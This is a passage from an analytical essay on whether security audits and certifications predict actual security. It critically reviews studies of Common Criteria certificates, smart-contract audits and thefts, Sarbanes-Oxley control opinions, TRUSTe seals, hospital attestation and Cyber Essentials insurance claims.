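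Opinions can still reveal bias if there are enough of them. Suppose a back-checker re-marks 200 controls from one auditor's reports and disagrees about 25. If the auditor was only inconsistent, the disagreements should split about evenly between the two directions. If the auditor passed 20 of the 25 and the back-checker failed them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about four times in 1,000. The auditor may be lenient, or the back-checker may be unusually strict, so several back-checkers would be needed to tell which. The firm may also have changed its systems between the two visits, which is a reason to keep copies of the evidence.

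Without an instrument that measures security, a regulator could still test auditors by planting faults at some firms, as long as the auditors didn't know which ones. In a theoretical paper, Rahman proposed secretly changing the thing an agent monitors and seeing whether the agent reports the change. Duflo and colleagues cite this proposal but used back-checks as a substitute.

Even an honest security audit would measure harm less directly than an honest pollution audit. A pollution reading measures something close to the harm, while a security audit checks controls, which are only a means of preventing harm. Better incentives for auditors would make audit results more accurate, but wouldn't show that firms with good results are harder to break into. Firms would also need a reason to act on the results. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat faced closure, while a software provider with a poor SOC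 2 report may lose few customers or none.

There is little direct evidence that payment biases security audits. The card scanners that passed the shop despite detecting serious faults gave a result that a paying merchant might want, but badly designed software would produce the same result. The payer's interest also doesn't always predict the direction of error. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* found that software vendors often gave flaws higher severity scores than the US database did, although vendors might be expected to play flaws down.

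Contests pay for findings, which gives auditors a reason to report too much. *SPECA* (2026) describes a contest with a $2 million prize pool on the software that runs the Ethereum blockchain. It drew 366 submissions and ended with 101 valid issues. Some of the others were probably duplicates, but the judges still had to read them all. Without the judges, readers could learn little about the code from a count of findings in such a contest.

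The payment-card industry would be a good place to repeat the Gujarat experiment, because its council already approves scanning services and tests them with planted faults. The council could let half of a group of merchants choose their own service and assign services to the rest at random for a fixed fee. Both halves would include disguised test shops. If the services passed more faulty test shops in the half that could choose, that would be evidence that competition for customers makes them lenient.

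## Certified products and the flaws found in them later

Auditors could report honestly, agree with one another, and still approve products that are easy to break into. Researchers can check for this by comparing audit results with the flaws and attacks discovered later. This is easier to do for products than for organisations, because Common Criteria certificates, many smart-contract audits, and large records of flaws and thefts are public.

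### What an assurance level grades

Common Criteria usually grades an evaluation with an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7. Each level is a package of assurance requirements for how the developer must document and test the product and how the laboratory must check it. Each requirement has its own steps, such as the three for test coverage. At the highest levels, the developer must verify the product's specification mathematically, but Janovsky and colleagues note that nobody has to prove that the finished program follows it.

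These levels measure how closely a product was examined, not how much protection it provides. Because the vendor chooses the requirements, a product with modest security claims can earn a high level. One version of Windows was certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and had no hostile intentions. A network camera was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect a device to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera against an attack from that network.

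If scrutiny works, though, products with higher levels should have fewer flaws left for outsiders to find, or at least less serious ones.

### Matching certificates to recorded flaws

To test this, Janovsky and colleagues collected all 5,356 certificates on the official Common Criteria website, of which 1,631 were active and the rest archived. They looked for the same products in the US National Vulnerability Database. The database lists the products that each flaw affects but not their certificates, so they used a program to compare names. The program counted a product as a match if it had the same vendor and main version number as the certified product and its name was close enough to the certificate's title. Two of the researchers independently checked the matches for 100 certificates, and 89% of the matches were correct.

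The program linked 362 certificates (7%) to at least one recorded flaw, and 3,114 flaws in all. The other 93% may also have had flaws, because the program found only 684 of the certified products in the database's product list and counted any product it couldn't find as having none. The researchers measured how many of the matches were wrong but not how many the program missed, and they treat their total as a lower bound.

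About 41% of the flaws were already public when the product received its certificate. The vendor may have fixed its copy before the evaluation, or the laboratory may have passed the product with the flaw still in it, and the public documents seldom make clear which. When Janovsky and colleagues compared flaws with assurance levels, they counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid.

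They also left out smartcards because smartcard makers mainly report flaws outside the database, so their products would have looked safer than they were. The program had linked 23 smartcard certificates to just two flaws, with 16 of those certificates linked to ROCA, a weakness in how certain chips generated keys.

### Slightly milder flaws at higher levels

The researchers used rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of products by assurance level follows their order by number of flaws or by severity (the average CVSS score of a product's flaws). A negative value means that products that received more scrutiny tended to have fewer or milder flaws.

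| What the evaluation graded | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
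| Security objectives | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Security requirements | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The overall level had practically no correlation with the number of flaws (−0.02), and that figure could easily be due to chance. Seven of the nine separate requirements had statistically significant but tiny correlations with the number of flaws.

The relation to severity is clearer. Janovsky and colleagues call it "strong" for the six requirements with correlations between −0.24 and −0.35, but "modest" would be fairer. Psychologists often call a correlation of 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Squaring the correlations shows that each requirement accounts for only 6% to 12% of the variation in severity ranks, and the overall level accounts for 8%. If the data roughly follow a bell curve, then of two flawed products with different levels, the one with the higher level will have the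 milder flaws about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A product without flaws has no average severity, so these correlations cover only products with a recorded flaw. Judging by the reported p-value, the correlation for the overall level comes from about 180 certificates. Successive versions of a product probably share many flaws, so the 180 aren't independent cases and the p-value overstates the evidence.

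Flaw remediation, which requires the vendor to have a procedure for receiving reports of flaws and fixing them, is the exception. Products with higher levels of it had slightly more recorded flaws. Janovsky and colleagues write that they found no positive relation, but they tested only for negative ones. A test for a positive relation would have given a p-value of about 0.006 for the number of flaws, below the study's threshold of 0.01. Because the table has ten rows, this result could still be due to chance. It could also arise because vendors that invite reports of flaws receive more of them.

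### What a count of disclosed flaws measures

Counts of flaws can mislead for the same reason as counts of breaches: the share that people find and report varies. Suppose one product has 100 flaws, and researchers find and report 10% of them. Another has only 50, but it is more popular, so researchers search it more and find and report 20%. Both end up with ten recorded flaws. Extra searching could therefore hide a real benefit of evaluation if well-known products tend to have higher assurance levels, while a lack of searching could make evaluation look more effective than it is if obscure products do. Janovsky and colleagues didn't adjust for popularity, so the correlation of −0.02 can't settle whether evaluation reduces the number of flaws.

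The type of product could also explain the result for severity, because CVSS gives higher scores to flaws that can be exploited remotely. For example, flaws might average 8 in network products and 5 in offline devices at every assurance level. If offline devices make up 80% of the products with high levels but only 20% of those with low levels, average severity will be 5.6 at high levels and 7.4 at low ones. Researchers could check for this by calculating the correlation separately for each type of product, such as operating systems or firewalls.

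Leaving out smartcards avoids one error but narrows what the result covers. According to Janovsky and colleagues, an earlier study of only EAL4+ certificates mainly described chips and smartcards, so the exclusion removed many of the most heavily scrutinised products. The correlation might be quite different if smartcards were included and their flaws properly recorded.

Some recorded flaws also lie outside what the laboratory evaluated. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 official updates to certificates, each issued after a flaw in the product had become public. Several stated that the flaw was outside the certified part of the product and gave the reasons only in an unpublished report. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product but ensured that the instructions told users to keep it switched off. Another fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three were public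 before the product was certified. The researchers count flaws anywhere in the product because customers expect a certificate to cover all of it. The count is therefore a fair test of certificates as customers understand them, but a harsh test of the laboratories, since it includes flaws in parts they did not evaluate.

The study includes no uncertified products for comparison, so it can't show whether certification itself helps. The most common kinds of flaw in certified products were much the same as in open-source software, but the rates could still be very different.

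### Audit findings and stolen money

Flaws are also an imperfect measure of harm, because attackers ignore most of them. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) cites a study that found attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 smart contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Thefts measure harm more directly, and large thefts from smart contracts are hard to hide because the transactions are public.

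Beyer compared 23,818 findings that 22 audit firms published between the start of 2022 and March 2026 with 218 attacks from the same period. The attacks cost about $7.76 billion. Errors in program logic, poor code quality and inadequate input checks made up 38% of the findings but caused only about 4% of the losses. Stolen keys (the secret codes that authorise transactions) caused 24% of the losses, and deceiving the people who approve transactions caused another 20%. Together with compromised suppliers and manipulated votes, these attacks caused 49.6% of the losses. Audits cover hardly any of them, because an auditor reading source code can't see how a firm stores its keys or whether its staff will fall for a trick.

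The figure of about half is sensitive to a few huge thefts. Without the largest, the $1.44 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025, the share drops to 38%. Beyer describes the $624 million theft from the Ronin Network as a case of stolen keys in one passage and as a flaw in code or signatures in another. The totals evidently don't count it as stolen keys, and counting it that way would raise the share to 58%. By number of attacks, the share is 32%.

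Beyer works at Oak Security, a firm that audits smart contracts, and concludes that audits are "narrowly effective but broadly incomplete". The data support "broadly incomplete" much better than "narrowly effective", because Beyer didn't match findings to attacks project by project. Logic errors could be common among the findings but cause no losses either because auditors found them all and developers fixed them, or because auditors wasted their time on errors that no attacker cared about.

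Trends in the findings are also hard to interpret. The share that auditors graded critical or high fell from 22.7% in 2022 to 15.0% in 2025, although Beyer describes it as stable between 15% and 17%. The code may have improved, but the number of firms publishing reports also grew, from 12 in 2022 to 17 in 2024. *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?*, an analysis of 160 reports from 26 firms, found that severity labels and definitions of scope vary widely among firms.

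### Attacks inside and outside the audited code

Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) matched attacks to audits in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*. DeFi (decentralised finance) means lending, trading and other financial services that run on smart contracts. They found 135 attacks on DeFi and related projects in the first half of 2026, and public audits from before the attack for 68 of them. They read the reports they could find to see whether the attacker had got in through something an auditor had examined. The attacker had done so in 20 cases and had got in another way in 46, and two cases were unclear.

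The 46 attacks outside the audited code caused 94% of the losses, or 72% excluding the two largest thefts. One attack came through another company's script on the project's website, and another through a signing key kept off the blockchain. Relying on the "audited" label would not have protected a customer against either.

The other 20 attacks went through code that at least one auditor had probably examined, although the researchers couldn't always confirm the version. The most relevant audit was between 3 and 56 months old, with a median of 18 months. Two of the three researchers work at ack3, which sells audits, and classing an attack as outside the audited code clears the auditor of blame. Only one person classified each case, so there is no measure of agreement between classifiers. Even so, nearly a third of the attacks in the firm's own data were classed as inside the audited code.

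### Audited and unaudited projects

In Beyer's data, 105 of the 218 attacks (48%) hit projects with at least one public audit. That figure can't show whether audited projects were at lower risk without the share of all projects that had an audit. If 73% had one, audited projects faced about a third of the risk that unaudited ones did, but if 46% had one, they faced slightly more. Both shares come from the samples in the two studies that compare audited projects with unaudited ones, and those studies disagree about whether audits help.

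Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, looked at 776 projects on two blockchains.

| | Attacked | Not attacked | All projects | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 23 | 540 | 563 | 4.1% |
| Not audited | 33 | 180 | 213 | 15.5% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that an audit can cut the probability of an attack by a factor of four, though they call this a rough approximation. The difference is too large to be chance, but the comparison doesn't adjust for anything else, and careful teams may both buy audits and protect their keys. The researchers recorded in June 2022, after the attacks, which projects had been audited. A project that survived had more time to get an audit, while one that collapsed after a theft may never have got one, which would make audits look better than they are. Projects that bought their first audit because of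 a theft would make audits look worse.

The larger study, *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025), avoids that problem by counting only audits from before launch. It followed 4,108 projects launched between 2020 and early 2025. Of these, 46% had an audit before launch and 4% suffered a theft within six months of launch. Audited projects had about 36% higher odds of a theft, even after adjustment for size, type and other recorded features. Landsman and colleagues don't believe audits cause thefts. Projects that depend on outside price data or run on several blockchains are riskier and also more likely to hire an auditor, and no adjustment captures all such differences.

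They then paired audited projects with unaudited ones whose features made them about equally likely to be audited. The difference in odds shrank to 16% and was no longer distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval from 18% lower odds to 62% higher). If the pairing worked, this rules out a benefit close to the fourfold one that Zhou and colleagues found, but not a small one.

A useful audit might have only a small effect on the total number of thefts. Suppose a third of attacks go through code that an auditor would examine, and an audit prevents half of those. The total then falls by about 17%, which is just inside the confidence interval, so the study is too small to distinguish such an audit from a useless one.

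Audits may also attract attackers. *Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Assurance* (2023) found that the price of a project's token rose by about 10%, relative to the market, in the two days from the release of an audit report. Landsman and colleagues cite other research in which deposits grew after audits. An audited project may therefore be harder to break into but more worth attacking, and the two effects could cancel out. Only the resulting risk matters to a depositor, but for someone testing whether the audit measures security, an unchanged number of thefts is ambiguous unless the study also tracks how much money was at stake.

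Landsman and colleagues report better results for the auditors with the largest market shares, but these depend on the method. In the full sample, projects that hired these auditors had more thefts than unaudited projects. After the researchers corrected for which projects chose to be audited, projects that hired the large firms did no better than those that hired smaller ones. The benefit appears when the researchers use the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment. They argue that teams with public code could then check it themselves and had less need of an expensive auditor, and that the release affected thefts only through the choice of auditor. But attackers could use the same tool to search public code for flaws, which would increase thefts whoever the auditor was. The large firms also do better under another method, based on which blockchains a project uses. A summary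 of the study by Lyandres (2024), *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols*, calls its evidence "descriptive" and reports no significant link between having an audit at launch and later thefts.

The study also links bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report, to fewer thefts. The simplest estimate is a reduction of 0.4 percentage points. The estimate that relies on ChatGPT's release is 28 points, which can't be the true size of the effect because only 4% of projects suffered a theft in their first six months. Nearly 80% of thefts happen in those months, and most bounty programmes start after launch, so a project that adopts one has often already survived part of its most dangerous period. Landsman and colleagues don't list project age among their controls. Comparing projects of the same age, with and without a bounty, would show how much of the difference remains.

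## Audited organisations and the breaches they suffer

Thefts from smart contracts are publicly recorded, but a firm that loses its customers' data can often avoid disclosing it, and its audit findings are usually private too. Researchers can study organisations only where both breach records and audit findings are available. They have done so for listed American companies, websites with trust seals and American hospitals, and an insurer has done something similar for small British firms.

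Listed companies must be audited, but websites and British firms choose whether to apply for a certificate. A difference between certified and uncertified ones may therefore come from who applies as much as from what the certifier checks.

### Audit opinions on listed companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's managers, as well as its auditor, to report whether they think its financial controls are effective. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) matched 58,937 reports on 3,398 companies from 2005 to 2015, by company and year, with a public list of 388 large breaches. Of these breaches, 213 had occurred at 184 of the companies.

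The main analysis covers only companies that had a breach, so it can show whether audit opinions are related to the type of breach, but not whether they are related to having one. The table gives the results for manual controls, and those for automated controls are similar. The third column is the estimated change in each breach type's share of breaches, in percentage points, when the auditor called the controls effective.

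| Type of breach | Breaches in the full list | Change in share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking or malware | 106 | +47 | 0.58 |
| Lost or stolen portable device | 103 | +88 | 0.39 |
| Accidental disclosure | 70 | +14 | 0.86 |
| Insider | 51 | −32 | 0.67 |
| Lost or stolen paper records | 20 | +20 | 0.71 |
| Unknown | 15 | −42 | 0.45 |
| Payment card fraud without hacking | 12 | −100 | 0.006 |
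| Lost or stolen desktop computer or server | 11 | +5 | 0.86 |

The changes add up to zero because every case is a breach of one type or another. Only the result for card fraud is statistically significant. If audit opinions were unrelated to breach type, the lowest of eight independent p-values would still be this low about 5% of the time.

The paper's abstract makes these results sound much stronger. It states that auditors had given adverse opinions (that the controls were not effective) in 100% of card breaches and about 33% of insider breaches, and favourable opinions in 88% of breaches through portable devices. These percentages closely match the regression coefficients, which are changes in shares, not counts of cases. Westland infers from the 88% that employees evade strict controls by carrying data out on laptops, but the p-value is 0.39, so there may be no real effect.

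The "100%" is based on at most twelve cases, because the full list contains only twelve card breaches and some of those may have hit unlisted firms. For card fraud, management's own report has a coefficient of +99 points, which almost cancels the auditor's −100. The model therefore predicts a card breach mainly in the unusual case where management called the controls effective and the auditor disagreed. A few such cases, perhaps even one, could produce the result.

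The audit opinions and the other variables in the model together explain 4% of the variation in hacking, the type of breach that most worries a customer choosing a payroll firm. That is no more than chance would produce. Westland concludes that these audits provide little information useful for controlling hacking. Their scope may be one reason. Westland lists sixteen areas that auditors commonly criticise in adverse opinions, such as tax accounting and inventory valuation, and considers only six likely to show up in breaches.

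A second analysis estimates the time between breaches. Companies go an average of 2,048 days without one, and Westland reports that a favourable audit opinion adds 175 days. Westland uses these figures to project that an adverse opinion raises the frequency of breaches by about 8.5% (175 ÷ 2,048). But the regression table gives the coefficient as −175, which would mean that companies with favourable opinions had *shorter* gaps between breaches. The sign changes in the next table without explanation. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 410 days shorter to 60 days longer. The model explains 0.66% of the variation, which Westland misreads as "around 2/3". The 8.5% figure is therefore not evidence that adverse opinions predict breaches.

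Westland's most direct test compares companies that had a breach with companies that did not. The two groups paid clearly different audit fees, but none of the six measures of their controls differed by more than chance would explain.

The study could easily have missed a real relation, so this doesn't show that the opinions are worthless. Auditors gave adverse opinions to only about 2% of companies in most of these years. About four of the 213 breaches would have followed an adverse opinion if the opinions were unrelated to breaches, and about eight if an adverse opinion marked a doubled risk. Counts that small are hard to tell apart, even before allowing for the breaches that never became public.

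### Why adverse opinions became rare

In 2004, when only some companies reported, auditors gave adverse opinions on 16.9% of them. The rate fell to 10.3% in 2005, the first year in which all listed companies reported, and to about 2% by 2009. Westland suggests that companies may have fixed their controls, at least in the areas that auditors examine, or that managers may have become better at convincing auditors that the controls worked.

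If controls really improved, companies with clean reports should rarely have to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Westland cites research by Sarah Rice and David Weber on companies that did have to, and most of these had previously claimed that their controls were effective. But when 98% of companies have clean reports, most corrections will come from those companies even if the reports are informative. If companies with adverse reports were ten times as likely to correct their accounts, about 83% of the corrections would still come from companies with clean reports.

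The incentives are stronger evidence for the less flattering explanation. Rice and Weber found that after a correction, lawsuits and the departure of managers and auditors were more likely if the company had admitted its weak controls beforehand. They found no sign that companies or auditors were more likely to be penalised for failing to report weaknesses, so a manager who expects trouble has little reason to disclose it early.

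Auditors seem to find problems that managers don't report. Westland cites an earlier finding that about 90% of the companies whose controls were judged ineffective in audited reports had declared them effective in their own reports for the same period.

### Trust seals and adverse selection

A compulsory audit covers good and bad companies alike. When certification is voluntary, the organisations that apply may be worse than those that don't, which economists call adverse selection. Health insurance is the usual example. People who expect to fall ill are keener to buy it, so an insurer that can't identify them ends up with customers who are sicker than average.

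Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this among websites. In the early 2000s, many sites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified privacy practices. Edelman checked the safety ratings of about half a million of the most popular sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a firm on whose advisory board Edelman sat. SiteAdvisor's programs gave each site a new email address to measure how much junk mail followed. They also installed any software the site offered, using an isolated computer, and scanned that computer for spyware.

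| | Untrustworthy | All sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |

A site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. In the same data, TRUSTe had certified 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites but only 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. Edelman shows that these two comparisons always agree, so a certificate is evidence that its holder is good only if good applicants are more likely than bad ones to end up with it.

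The seal presumably didn't make anyone's site worse. Suppose a seal costs $1,000 a year. An honest shop with loyal customers might gain $500 in extra sales from it, while a dishonest site that relies on strangers' trust might gain $3,000. If both can pass the check, only the dishonest site will buy the seal. A stricter check can prevent this by making the seal much more expensive for the dishonest site, which would have to change its behaviour or spend money hiding it.

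TRUSTe's check was not strict. According to Edelman, it relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices and on complaints from users. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. One certified site offered "free" gifts to visitors. In Edelman's test, an email address given to that site received 485 different messages a week.

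Popular and complex sites might be more likely to seek seals and, for innocent reasons, more likely to fail automated tests. Edelman adjusted for traffic and type of web address, and separately compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The relation between seals and failed tests was considerably weaker in the second comparison but still statistically significant.

A more serious objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe never promised. TRUSTe's rules did not limit the volume of email, bundled spyware or links to dangerous sites, so a site could follow every rule and still count as untrustworthy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether TRUSTe enforced its own standard. However, Edelman argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practices, and the comparison is a fair test of whether the seal was reliable in that sense.

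Edelman also expected the problem to grow, because a new certifier needs respectable members to build a reputation, which less respectable sites can then exploit until the public notices. Archived lists of TRUSTe's members fit this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by the later ratings, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 1998 figure means little because there were so few members. The ratings also date from the end of the period, so Edelman had to assume that sites had not changed. A site that behaved badly in 1999 and then reformed or closed would make the early members look better than they were.

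By contrast, only 3 of the 287 sites (1.0%) certified by TRUSTe's main rival, BBBOnLine, were untrustworthy. If certified sites were no better than others, a count this low would still occur about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the seal was informative. Among complex sites, the published table shows a negative relation between certification and trustworthiness, larger than TRUSTe's but not statistically significant, although the text describes it as positive. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it examined them in more detail than TRUSTe did. It was also slow, and had issued only 631 certificates, fewer than the less demanding TRUSTe. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

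### Hospitals that attested

A researcher can partly correct for selection by following organisations before and after they are certified. Kwon and Johnson (2018) did this with American hospitals in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*. The US government had set aside $27 billion to pay hospitals and doctors for using electronic health records. To qualify, most hospitals had to attest that they met federal criteria, including some on protecting patients' data. According to Adler-Milstein (2013), a hospital attests by reporting that it has met the criteria, so attestation is closer to a self-declaration than to an audit.

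Kwon and Johnson matched attesting hospitals with others that had seemed about as likely to attest, and compared how the two groups changed. Suppose attesting hospitals went from 6 outside break-ins per 100 hospitals to 4, while the matched hospitals went from 6 to 5. The estimated effect of attestation would be one fewer break-in per 100 hospitals, because the matched hospitals also had one fewer without attesting. This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as a permanently better security team. It fails if the groups would have changed differently anyway, for example because hospitals attested just after hiring such a team.

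Kwon and Johnson found that attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement in the following year. Accidental breaches by staff at these hospitals rose at first and fell later. The study found no link between attestation and deliberate breaches by staff.

Accidents may have risen temporarily because nurses and clerks made mistakes while learning a new system, or they may only have seemed to rise because the new system recorded mistakes that nobody would have noticed on paper. Hospitals that attested had also started using an electronic records system, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the security criteria from that of the new software.

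Breaches can also affect compliance. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 hospitals and a model in which compliance and breaches can each affect the other. In hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance (as the hospitals perceived it), but compliance had no effect on breaches. A simple correlation would have made it look as if these hospitals could prevent breaches by complying better. The same problem affects any study that matches audits and breaches by year, as Westland's does, because the breach may have come first and prompted the adverse opinion.

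Hospitals may also adopt the same security practice for different reasons. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) assembled a panel of more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches, over four times as many breaches as in Westland's analysis. They distinguish "symbolic" adopters, which act mainly for appearances, from "substantive" ones, and propose that the benefit of security spending depends on the kind of adopter. An audit that records only whether a control exists would give both kinds of hospital the same mark.

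### Insurance claims by Cyber Essentials holders

Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certification scheme built on five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, access limits, malware protection and prompt updates. At the basic level, an assessor reviews an organisation's answers to a questionnaire. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests. In October 2024, the cyber security minister Feryal Clark said in a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that the government could now prove that the scheme works. As proof, Clark said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without the certificate.

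*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes this figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate, not to the government. The insurance is for organisations with a turnover under £20 million. *Cyber Liability Insurance*, by IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government, gives the limit of cover as £25,000.

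The comparison group for the 92% figure is harder to identify. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) describes an earlier version of the figure, 80%, as a comparison with uncertified organisations that have the same insurance policy. If the 92% was calculated the same way, the comparison group is one insurer's uncertified customers, not British organisations in general.

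The official sources don't give the number of policies or claims on either side. DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), from the ministry responsible for the scheme, repeats the 92% figure, but its footnote cites only certificate statistics and the scheme's website and gives no calculation. A predecessor ministry, DCMS, told Parliament it did not know how many payouts the insurance made each year. In December 2025 the minister Narayan (2025) said the government holds no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the past year, and cited the 92% instead.

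Without the counts, outsiders cannot judge how precise the figure is. If it came from 2 claims against 25 in groups of equal size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 66% to 98% fewer claims. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) put the reduction at 60% for small and medium-sized firms, the following year's review put it at 80%, and by October 2024 it was 92%. Certified firms' claims had therefore fallen from 40% to 8% of the others', a fivefold drop in about two years. Anne W points out that the five controls had stayed the same. A change in who bought the insurance, in how the provider did the calculation, or in a small number of claims seems a more likely explanation than a fivefold change in how well the controls work.

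Selection probably accounts for part of the difference. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held a certificate in early 2024. Those few may well have been unusually careful before they applied. Suppose there are 1,000 careful firms with a 1% risk of an incident each year and 1,000 careless ones with a 5% risk. If 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones get a certificate that changes nothing, 1.8% of certified firms will have an incident, compared with 4.2% of the others. The certificate would appear to prevent 57% of incidents. Selection alone could not produce a 92% difference in this example, because the difference would be only 80% even if every careful firm and no careless firm had the certificate.

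Claims also depend on whether firms remember to claim. A firm that chose and paid for a policy knows it has one, while a firm that got cover free with a certificate may forget it. If the certificate halved the number of incidents, and holders of free policies claimed for one incident in six while buyers claimed for all of them, the insurer would see about 92% fewer claims. An easy check would be to compare certified and uncertified firms that all bought their own policies.

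Nearly everyone who promotes the figure has an interest in it. The insurance provider and IASME do business through the scheme, CyberSmart sells help with certification, and DSIT's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* states that the government wants more organisations to hold the certificate. These interests are a reason to publish the counts, though they don't make the figure wrong.

Other evidence for the scheme concerns earlier steps in the argument. In the UK government's evaluation, published on the day of Clark's speech, 82% of surveyed users were confident that the controls protect against common threats. The evaluation also cites a 2015 test in which the controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, while none were mitigated without them. The test supports the claim that the controls work when an organisation applies them, but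 it does not show how many certificate holders apply them all year.

IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* describes St James's Place, a wealth-management firm that requires the Plus certificate throughout its network of partners and reports about 80% fewer security incidents. Because every partner had to take part, the drop can't be explained by careful partners choosing to get certified. The summary mentions no comparison group, though, so other improvements at the firm, or an unusually bad year before the requirement, could also explain the drop.

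### Separating cause from selection

If careful firms are the ones that apply for a certificate, customers can use it to find them, even if it didn't change those firms at all. But a government that wants to make the certificate compulsory needs to know that it causes fewer breaches. In the example above, compulsory certification would leave the average risk at 3%, and the certificate would no longer help customers find careful firms.

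A lottery would be the cleanest way to test whether certification reduces breaches. IASME reports that a funded programme helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations get Cyber Essentials Plus at no cost. If such a programme had too many applicants, it could choose among them at random and follow both groups. Researchers should then compare all winners with all losers, whether or not they got certified, because the losers who pay for their own certificate are probably the most motivated. Suppose 80% of winners and 10% of losers get certified, and the winners' risk of a breach is 0.7 percentage points lower. Dividing that reduction by 0.7, the difference in certification rates, gives a reduction of one percentage point for organisations that got certified only because they won.

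A programme with 311 winners is far too small to detect a difference in breaches, but it is large enough to detect a difference in how often simulated attacks succeed, because they succeed much more often than breaches occur. Using outside testers would also avoid the bias from uneven reporting, because they know which of their attacks succeeded.

Customers' demands could serve the same purpose where a lottery isn't possible. In October 2024, several large UK banks agreed to explore a bigger role for Cyber Essentials in vetting their suppliers, according to Clark. Suppliers that get certified because a bank requires it are less self-selected than those that volunteer. If a bank introduced the requirement for a random half of its suppliers a year before the rest, the other half would serve as a control group for that year.

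Researchers could also compare listed companies just above and just below the size at which they need an auditor's opinion on their controls. The two groups should closely resemble each other, so a difference in breaches would probably come from the audit. This would likely be hard to do with public breaches, since the 3,398 companies in Westland's data had only 213 in about a decade, and few of those companies would be close to the size limit.

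Researchers can also look at harms that a certificate should not affect. The five Cyber Essentials controls, for example, do not stop someone from leaving a box of paper files on a train. If certified firms also lost 92% fewer paper files, the likely explanation would be that careful firms get certified. Kwon and Johnson's hospital study includes a rough check of this kind. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first but no fewer deliberate breaches by staff, which is some evidence that they were not simply better run in every way.

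These designs are harder to apply to SOC 2 and ISO 27001, whose audit findings normally stay private, and no outcome study of comparable size seems to exist for either. Insurers could supply some of the missing data, because they often ask applicants for cyber insurance about their certificates and controls, and later learn which of them had a loss large enough to claim for. If insurers published claims by certificate, firm size and policy type, with the number of policies in each group, outsiders could compare claim rates between certified and uncertified firms.

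## Cases in which certified systems or audits failed

Insurers' claim counts could show whether certified firms suffer fewer losses, but not why some of them still suffer losses. An investigator can sometimes find the reason by tracing one system from its audit to the attack and looking for the inference that failed.

### What one breach can prove

Suppose a certificate halves a firm's annual risk of a breach, from 3% to 1.5%, and 10,000 firms hold it. About 150 of them will have a breach this year, and each breach could be reported as a failure of the certificate, even though it prevented about 150 others. If a certificate is meant only to lower the risk of a breach, evidence that it fails has to come from comparing breach rates, not from individual breaches.

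A single breach at a certified firm is some evidence about whether the certificate works, if the observer picked the firm beforehand. Suppose a customer thinks a certificate is equally likely to halve the risk of a breach or to do nothing. If the customer's own certified supplier then has a breach, the probability that the certificate does nothing rises from 50% to 67%. A breach in the news is weaker evidence. Reporters look for breached firms and would have found some whether or not the certificate reduces risk, so the story should leave the customer close to 50%.

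Cases are more useful for testing a single step, such as the claim that an auditor examined the evidence before writing the conclusion. That claim involves no probabilities, so one document can refute it for that audit. Whether the finding applies to other audits depends on what they have in common with this one. A fault in a template, a rule or a software library affects everyone who uses it, while a tired auditor's mistake may affect only one client.

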